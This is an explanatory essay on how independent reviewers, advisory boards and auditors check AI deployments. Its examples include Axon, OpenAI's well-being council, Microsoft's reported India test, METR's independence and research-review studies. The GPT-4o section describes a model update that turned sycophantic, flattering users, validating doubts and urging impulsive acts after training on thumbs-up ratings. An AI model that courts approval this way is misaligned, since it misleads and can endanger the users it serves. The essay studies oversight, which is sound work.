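Axon halted the plan. Public criticism, the halt and the resignations came within days of each other, so it is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed. A reviewer can also resign only once. The nine who resigned gave up their early knowledge of Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the most valuable things about the board.

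Axon later bought a maker of military drones, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that matched faces against a watch list. The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the board's 2019 advice, since the board had objected that the technology wasn't reliable enough, and it has improved since then. But Axon was free to decide for itself that it had improved enough. An advisory board can guard against this by stating what evidence would change its advice and asking the company to agree, while relations are still good, on who will judge that evidence.

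### The council that opposed adult mode

OpenAI set up a similar body in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members as researchers and other experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said the council would advise on product decisions while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

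The same month, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting, all eight members of the council warned against it. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children would almost certainly find a way to use it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

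OpenAI could test the second warning. At one point, its age-prediction system reportedly classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have let millions of minors through. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A similar error rate might be tolerable for a film service, but it is harder to accept when a lonely fifteen-year-old could become attached to a chatbot.

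OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the council objected, though it postponed the release more than once. In March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to all three groups, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. Both rely on the Financial Times. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper and, according to Android Authority, wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

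The council therefore got most of what it wanted, but perhaps only because people with more power agreed with it. Its advice may have helped persuade them, since an adviser's objection can give a worried employee or investor an argument to use. But nobody outside OpenAI can measure this influence, and the council could not have counted on it, because the same unanimous objection might have achieved nothing if investors had liked the feature.

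The public also learned of the objection from a newspaper. If OpenAI had been required to publish the council's advice and its own response, it would have had to say publicly whether a 12 per cent error rate was acceptable and, if so, why.

### GPT-4o: "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

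OpenAI ran automatic tests on each update, had experienced staff talk to the model, tested its safety, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The automatic tests generally looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

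The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that launching was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The company then judged the model partly by whether users liked it, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on that test. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

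Still, this is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened often, their unease would be a poor reason to cancel an update. The testers also hadn't said what was wrong, so nobody knew what to fix.

A power to delay the launch would have suited this case better than a power to block it. With a few extra days, the testers could have collected the replies that bothered them, and someone could have written a test to measure how common such replies were. The update added nothing users urgently needed. OpenAI promised more than delays, saying it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. But OpenAI still decides when an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

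In the health service, the equivalent might be an interpreter who reads the Portuguese test interviews and says the assistant sounds impatient. She can't prove that this will make patients hang up. It would be unreasonable to let her cancel the project on that basis, but someone should listen to the interviews with her before launch.

### The India test

Reviewers can use their powers only if someone tells them about the deployment. Microsoft has described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, under processes dating from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

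In a June 2024 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald also carried, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, said Microsoft had avoided this review. In 2022, Microsoft was quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had started the tests without the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

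Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this at the time, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Two other sources bear on the dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had received disturbing replies from a chatbot called Sydney in November 2022, months before the new Bing became notorious under that name. This fits Kokotajlo's description of the strange behaviour but doesn't identify the model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports more directly that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. Hagey relied on insiders, who could be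 the same people who told Kokotajlo. The unapproved test probably happened, but these sources don't prove it.

According to the summary, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

If these accounts are right, the safety board's power to refuse was useless in India because nobody asked it first. By the time the board knew, Microsoft had launched the system and people were using it, so an objection would have meant withdrawing it. A health service could reduce this risk by setting up its booking software so that the assistant can't reach a real patient until the reviewers have entered a code for the exact version they examined. Someone could still get around this requirement, but it would be difficult to do so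 by mistake or to call it a misunderstanding.

### Bodies that can refuse

Meta has to obey its Oversight Board when the Board decides that a post must stay up or come down. On wider questions of policy, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

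Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board, and "in part" can describe many degrees of compliance. Even so, the rate is respectable for advice that Meta is free to reject, which may be partly because Meta has to respond in public. Meta gave the Board the final say on individual posts but kept it on policy. The binding decisions probably burden Meta less than the recommendations do, since restoring one post affects few people and a policy change can affect billions.

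An AI deployment looks much more like the larger matter. A board that could correct any summary the interview assistant writes, but could only make suggestions about the assistant itself, would lack the power it most needs. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies that can make binding decisions, with funding the company can't withdraw and members it can remove only for cause. They acknowledge that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but argue that the problem of restraining a powerful private company is the same.

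OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the authority in 2024 to stop the release of a model over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*. The committee was led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and all four of its members at the time also sat on OpenAI's board of directors. Heise questioned how such a committee could be independent.

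One advantage of the overlap is that directors have legal authority over the company, which a panel of outside professors would not. But that authority may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days he was reinstated and most of the directors were leaving the board.

Whether a committee refuses also depends on what it is told. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how OpenAI would have handled a warning at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer the case to the company's leaders and the directors. The leaders chose what to do, and the directors could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group after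 consulting the directors, its membership rotated every year, and nothing protected its members from removal. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore relied for information on people chosen by the executive they were meant to restrain.

Caputo bases his remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can't be dismissed at will. He suggests that the directors ratify appointments to the internal safety teams, that team members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside money for their work regardless of the company's growth.

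The US military uses a different kind of refusal, in which officials can withhold a required approval. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military could field it. The under secretary for research and engineering also had to approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

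| Body | What it can stop | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's treatment of a particular post | Outsiders whom Meta can't remove for their decisions | No binding power over policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | Directors of OpenAI | Relies on the company for information |
| Approvals under Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Development and fielding of certain autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials | Exemptions, and a waiver for urgent military need |

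The first of the two military approvals comes before the department has spent most of the money, when refusing is cheapest. The officials are also responsible for whether the armed forces have the weapons they need, so they have reasons to care about delay as well as safety. But they are not independent, because they all serve in the same department. The directive also let the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, and it exempted some systems outright, including certain operator-supervised defences that protect bases against sudden attack.

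### Should reviewers have a veto?

The argument for a veto is that organisations are most likely to ignore advice when it matters most. Axon followed quite a lot of its board's advice when doing so required little sacrifice, but when the chief executive badly wanted to announce something, the company disregarded the board's view and even its right to be consulted. A veto would also make project teams talk to reviewers earlier, since they would not want to discover an objection after spending their budget.

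However, a veto gives the decision to people who may not suffer from a delay. Reviewers who approve the interview assistant will have to explain their decision to an inquiry if a patient dies, but if they block it and a patient dies in the queue, people are unlikely to connect the death to their decision.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose, as before, that nurses miss 400 suicidal patients a year. The assistant would miss 40 if it is sound and 1,200 if it has a hidden fault. Two more months of either review or real use would reveal which it is. If the assistant is sound, waiting two months means about 60 extra missed patients. If it is faulty, launching now means about 133 extra. Someone who cares equally about the patients missed by waiting and those missed by launching should wait if the chance of a fault is above 31 per cent, because 60 ÷ (60 + 133) is about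 0.31.

| Who decides | Chance of a fault above which they would wait |
|---|---|
| Someone who weighs both kinds of harm equally | 31% |
| A reviewer who gives harm from delay a tenth of the weight | 4% |
| A project manager who gives harm from launching a tenth of the weight | 82% |

If the chance of a fault is 15 per cent, the reviewer would block a launch that is worth making, and if it is 60 per cent, the manager would launch an assistant that should wait. Moving the decision between the manager and the reviewer therefore replaces one bias with its opposite. Which bias is worse depends on what the AI is used for. A faulty update to a chatbot's tone can be withdrawn within a day or so, but a faulty weapon can kill someone before anybody notices the fault.

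A veto can also diffuse responsibility, as double-checking can in hospitals. Reviewers may hesitate to mention a vague doubt if it could stop a launch, and the vague doubts about GPT-4o turned out to be the useful ones. An organisation that has to obey its reviewers also has a stronger reason to choose agreeable ones. Caputo accepts that strong internal safety teams would slow companies down and take resources from useful products, but he thinks they are still worthwhile because a company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good.

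The number of objections needed to block a project also matters. Three reviewers who each independently object to one sound project in ten would block 27 per cent of sound projects if any one of them could refuse, but only 2.8 per cent if two had to agree. But requiring two objections also lets more real flaws through.

The health service could deal with this by letting any reviewer delay the launch but only a majority refuse it. A reviewer could delay it for up to two weeks, as long as she said what worried her and what test would settle it. The interpreter who thought the assistant sounded impatient could use this power. Some results would block the launch automatically, such as a rate of missed alerts above the agreed limit in any language. The service would set those limits before anyone saw the results and knew whom the limits would inconvenience.

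The reviewers may be wrong and patients are waiting, so a named senior official who answers for both the waiting list and patient safety should still be able to overrule a refusal. Before the launch, she should have to publish the reviewers' objection beside her reasons for overruling it. She might still make a bad decision, but she couldn't later claim that nobody had warned her, and the reviewers wouldn't have to resign to make their objection public.

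## How are the reviewers themselves held to account?

The official who overrules the reviewers has to publish her reasons, but the reviewers may never have to account for their own work. Suppose they approve the invented interview assistant, and a year later an inquiry finds that it missed hundreds of suicidal patients who spoke one of the six languages. The signed report could look the same whether the reviewers worked carefully and were unlucky, or one of them skimmed the transcripts, hoped for a job at the developer, or knew about the fault and kept quiet.

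| Failure | In the health service | Main remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reviewer signs for 2,000 interviews but reads only 1,900 | A second reviewer repeats a random sample | It can't reveal a question that nobody asked |
| Capture by the client | She softens a finding because she wants another contract | Disclosure of ties, and a waiting period before she can work for the developer | Friendships are hard to list or forbid |
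| Overclaiming | She calls the assistant safe after testing it only in the daytime | Published methods and reasons | Patients may see only the word "safe" |
| Silence | She finds a fault and leaves it out | Legal protection for colleagues who report it | Somebody still has to take the risk |
| Leaking | She tells a rival company how the assistant works | Restricted files, and loss of her registration | Fewer colleagues can check her work |

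Repeat checks worked well on pollution readings in Gujarat, and they would catch some negligence here too. If the reviewer invented her marks for 100 of the 2,000 interviews, and half of the invented marks look wrong on a second reading, then one mark in 40 is detectable. A colleague who rereads 60 interviews at random has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. Rereading 120 would raise the chance to 95 per cent and take ten hours, at five minutes each.

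Overclaiming is easier to spot when a reviewer's report specifies which claim a test was designed to support, as OpenAI recommends. For example, "The assistant alerted a nurse in 250 daytime interviews in Portuguese" leaves much less room for exaggeration than "The assistant is safe".

Withdrawing a reviewer's registration and suing her are stronger remedies, but they require a regulator or a court. Accountants and medical device certifiers have faced both remedies for years.

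### Who inspects the accountants?

American accounting firms largely supervised one another until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit listed companies must register with the PCAOB, a non-profit that can fine them or revoke their registration. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and the others at least once every three years.

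The Act also stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand over a client after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that client again. Separate federal rules forbid most direct business relationships between auditor and client, so an accounting firm with ties to Anthropic like Accenture's would have trouble qualifying as the company's auditor.

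The PCAOB's inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. They record a deficiency when the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 46 per cent of inspected audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

These rates overstate the problem, though they still look terrible for a profession that has had inspectors for two decades. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and a deficiency means the auditor did too little work, not necessarily that the accounts are wrong. Some evidence also suggests that inspection helps. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of whom were in countries that refused to admit the PCAOB's inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely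 to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

An official who left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015 brought confidential inspection information with him, and KPMG later obtained lists of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff used the information to recheck their work before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Many inspectors come from audit firms because they need to know how the firms work, and they may hope to return. A waiting period before moving from the PCAOB to an audit firm would have made this scheme harder.

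The public also sees only part of what the inspectors find. Their reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, and criticism of a firm's quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problem within a year. The chance to keep criticism private gives firms a reason to act quickly, but without company names, investors can't tell whether a deficient audit was of a company they own shares in.

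Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could punish auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. They also call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry in either direction. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which the new body might oversee. Not every contributor endorsed every proposal, but it is encouraging that people who do this work are asking for supervision.

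The paper also recommends that AI companies, among others, fund independent assessments of auditors' quality. That could recreate the original conflict of interest, because developers would be helping to pay for the ratings of the people who examine them. A compulsory fee would be safer, and listed companies already pay one to support the PCAOB.

The threat to revoke a registration is also harder to carry out when there are few reviewers. Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later, leaving four firms to audit most large companies. AI has a handful of established evaluators, and revoking the registration of one might delay safety reviews across the industry. A regulator would therefore need milder penalties, such as barring one person or requiring a second evaluator to repeat the work.

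### Eight visits to a breast-implant factory

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify many medical devices. National authorities designate and supervise them, and manufacturers choose and pay them. One such body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. In 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and discovered the fraud. At least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

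According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. In that period it never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The German patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

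The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. National law governed whether patients could claim damages from a negligent certifier, and national courts disagreed. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and an appeal court in Paris found the certifier negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

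Both sides had a point. PIP deliberately deceived its inspectors by hiding the industrial gel when they came, but a certifier that always announces its visits and never looks at the product makes fraud fairly easy. The litigation also shows how slowly liability works, since the Paris ruling came 11 years after the implants left the market.

The EU has since tightened the rules. Under its 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and a lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance. All existing ones had to reapply for designation. The stricter process left too few to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get older devices recertified.

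The developer of the interview assistant could do something similar to what PIP did by giving reviewers a large, expensive model and connecting patients to a cheaper one. Every document about the larger model would be accurate. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the developer's computing bills with the number of interviews, or by sending unannounced test patients through the public service. If she had only read the documents, a court might struggle to decide whether she was negligent, because negligence usually depends on what a competent person in her position would have done. In November, OpenAI said there were no standards for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

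There is more agreement about testing in general. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network set up by nine countries and the European Union to improve the science of AI evaluation, published a best-practice document. A court or regulator could judge a reviewer's conduct against such guidance, though following it would not prove that the reviewer's conclusion was right.

### Is METR independent enough?

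METR has better access to leading developers than almost any other evaluator, so its own accountability matters a great deal. Four days after Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator and compared such evaluators to banking supervisors, SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it could not do the job. The newsletter essay makes several separate objections:

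- **Social ties.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some people from AI labs. SE Gyges argues that comparable ties would probably disqualify an accountant.
- **Size.** METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Free computing.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. SE Gyges values these at millions of dollars.
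- **Donors.** METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.
- **Power.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The objection about power is the strongest, because it would apply even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. A bank can't remove its supervisor for writing an awkward report, but METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. That is still true even though Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes in October, a change SE Gyges could not have known about.

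The objection about donors is weaker. SE Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it was about 14 per cent of the total, and METR could probably survive without it. A more sweeping accusation about the same donors drew nearly five million views on X, but Protos says in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that it had not verified the claim. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is at issue, replied that all his Anthropic shares were in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. That answers a charge of profiteering, though the foundation can still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

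METR has tightened its rules on donations. In a post on a forum for effective altruists, its founder, Beth Barnes, argued that METR has to keep up with the latest safety research and so must hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies. She conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept donations made by such employees or at their direction. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises that if it can't remove a conflict, it will disclose it in the reports affected.

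Barnes is right that some ties are hard to avoid. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people with that experience know where a developer's documents are likely to be incomplete. But reviewers don't need friends at the company under review to have expertise. METR could keep a researcher off reviews of a company where she has close friends or a partner. If it can't spare her, it could state in the report which part she worked on. If METR discloses only that "some METR staff" have ties, readers can't tell whether those people wrote the findings.

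SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest in public. METR should do it, because the review would cost little relative to its budget and could dispel some suspicions that METR's own assurances can't.

METR may also have difficulty passing Anthropic's own test of independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out both operational and financial dependence on the company under review, and METR needs developers' models and free tokens for much of its research. Because it gets them from several companies, no single one could easily shut it down, but a dispute with Anthropic would still harm its work.

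### What METR left out

METR's published work is the best evidence about its independence. METR criticized one Anthropic risk report in May and another in November, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish either criticism.

METR has described how its relationships with companies affected its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal.

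METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the need for good working relationships influenced that option and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice, but METR may have demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers can't compare the standards it applied. METR could list every claim it dropped, with the reason, and let an evaluator with no stake in the relationship check whether the omissions favoured the companies.

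Reviewing the same company repeatedly could make this problem worse. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November, and METR had already reviewed part of the February report and tested Anthropic's monitoring. Its reviewers must understand the company far better than they did a year ago, but they also have more to lose if it stops inviting them. The accountants' compromise would suit this case. METR would stay on, but the person in charge of its Anthropic work would change every few years.

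Precautions against leaks can make checks like these harder. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but sceptical colleagues can't challenge work they aren't allowed to see. At least one person outside the project should have permission to read everything and question the conclusions.

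### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Besides its open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, which has its own independence and transparency policy, will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators describe their terms under the same headings, readers will be able to see which accepted worse conditions.

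But disclosure has limited effect when no one can penalise a bad answer. An evaluator can report that its contract falls short of the standard and carry on. The forum's members are also competitors and colleagues in a small field, so they may be reluctant to criticise one another in public.

In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI is the company under review, but it also decides whether to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security problems. It has a fair interest in keeping out someone with shares in a rival, but no similar reason to object to a reviewer who is too friendly towards OpenAI, so somebody else should check for that. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. This helps if OpenAI is uncooperative, but gives the public no way to complain about Transluce.

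An assessor's ties to its client can change quickly. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But an assessor that might sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and an ordinary ban on owning shares in the client would not cover this. The contract could require Goodfire to disclose any takeover talks and stop assessing OpenAI while they last.

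### What lawmakers would ask of a reviewer

Illinois' SB 315 (2026), as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers of advanced AI to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with one section of the law. That section also requires developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

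The clause requires the developer to hire an auditor, but the auditor only has to be an independent third party. The word "retain" suggests that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A compliance audit is also narrower than a safety assessment. A developer could publish a weak framework and follow it exactly, and the auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. That report would still be useful, because companies don't always do what they say, but the public could easily mistake it for a finding that the company's AI is safe.

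Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with reviewers. As drafted that year, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that the law covers. The agency would publish information about them, let anyone report misconduct, and keep each report until ten years after the auditor left the register. The bill would also forbid auditors to stop their employees from reporting violations to the authorities. The health service couldn't judge an auditor's competence from the register, but it could find out who the auditor was before hiring it. A junior reviewer who saw her boss delete a finding would have somewhere to report it.

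Under the spring 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI systems. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the certifier lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. Developers of certified systems would get a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage.

That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make a certifier's mistakes more harmful to others. If a careless certifier had approved the interview assistant, a patient's family might lose its case against the developer because of that approval. The bill would be fairer if it let the family sue the certifier and required the certifier to carry enough insurance to pay. Insurance would raise the price of certification and might keep small non-profits out,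 but a body whose approval can defeat someone's claim should be able to compensate them for its mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors from some legal risks, but only if they acted in good faith and followed established best practice. This seems a sensible balance for reviewers who publish criticism. A developer shouldn't be able to bankrupt METR over an honest finding, but the protection shouldn't cover an evaluator that never ran its tests.

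### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the OpenAI post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of safety controls. Both descriptions cover what the companies will do, but neither mentions a register of evaluators, a body that could discipline evaluators, or a penalty for a careless report.

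The companies therefore have a lot of freedom to decide who counts as independent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. OpenAI even counts its agreement with Goodfire towards its commitments under the accord, although Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Unlike an accountant with a similar arrangement, who would have to satisfy a regulator, Goodfire has to satisfy only OpenAI that it is independent.

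## Does review change what is deployed?

An independent and well-supervised review can still leave a system unchanged. Finding out whether review makes a difference requires following many projects after the review and comparing what their owners planned with what they built. Few people have done this for AI. The larger studies cover university research, conference papers and hiring software.

### Stanford's condition on funding

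A large AI institute at Stanford University withholds research grants until the researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. The institute first picked the proposals it wanted to fund. Each included a short statement of the project's risks to society and what the researchers would do about them. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying projects and could ask the researchers to respond before it made a recommendation to the institute, which kept the final decision.

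The board reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten seed projects to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every one. Reviewers of a large project on AI tutors worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher. Reviewers of a project on sensing stress at work asked for design features that would protect people from oppressive employers and governments. The researchers made a weaker promise, to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published.

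According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, 58 per cent of survey responses from researchers on 23 of the 35 seed projects indicated that the review had influenced the project's design. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 37 to 77 per cent, because there were so few responses. If the review influenced none of the twelve projects that didn't answer, the share across all 35 is about 38 per cent.

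The word "influenced" can also mean very little. In interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One of the four was considering rebuilding the whole study around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the reviewers asked about, so it was too late to change anything. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied for the grant because it came with the review.

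The reviewers' comments are more convincing than the survey. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, reviewers raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This is good evidence that outsiders notice risks that project teams miss, though it doesn't show that the teams acted on them.

By November 2024, the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that gives out the grants, describes one team that was building a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The team realised that someone could use it to design poisons, and the board pushed for stronger precautions than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the board for more help. The institute gives no new figure for how many projects changed.

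### What authors do after a rejection

Stanford's reviewers see a project before most of the work starts and while the researchers still need the money, whereas reviewers at AI conferences see a finished paper and lose their power over it once the conference decides. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to papers after they leave review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. They identified 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, traced 446 of them to a later public version, and compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the concern.

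| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

The third group includes authors who removed personal identifiers, added safety tests or restricted access to their data. The researchers also read 25 review histories in full. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

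The 17 per cent could overstate or understate the effect of ethics review. Some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. But the study leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had to satisfy the reviewers, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some of the 1,411 papers with no confirmed later version may be such projects.

Stanford's 58 per cent comes from researchers' reports about themselves, while ICLR's 17 per cent comes from comparing documents, so the gap doesn't show that early review tied to funding works more than three times as well. A fairer comparison uses the four of 16 Stanford interviewees, or 25 per cent, who could name a change. With so few people, the difference from 17 per cent could easily be chance. Early review still makes sense, because a team can't redesign an experiment it has already run.

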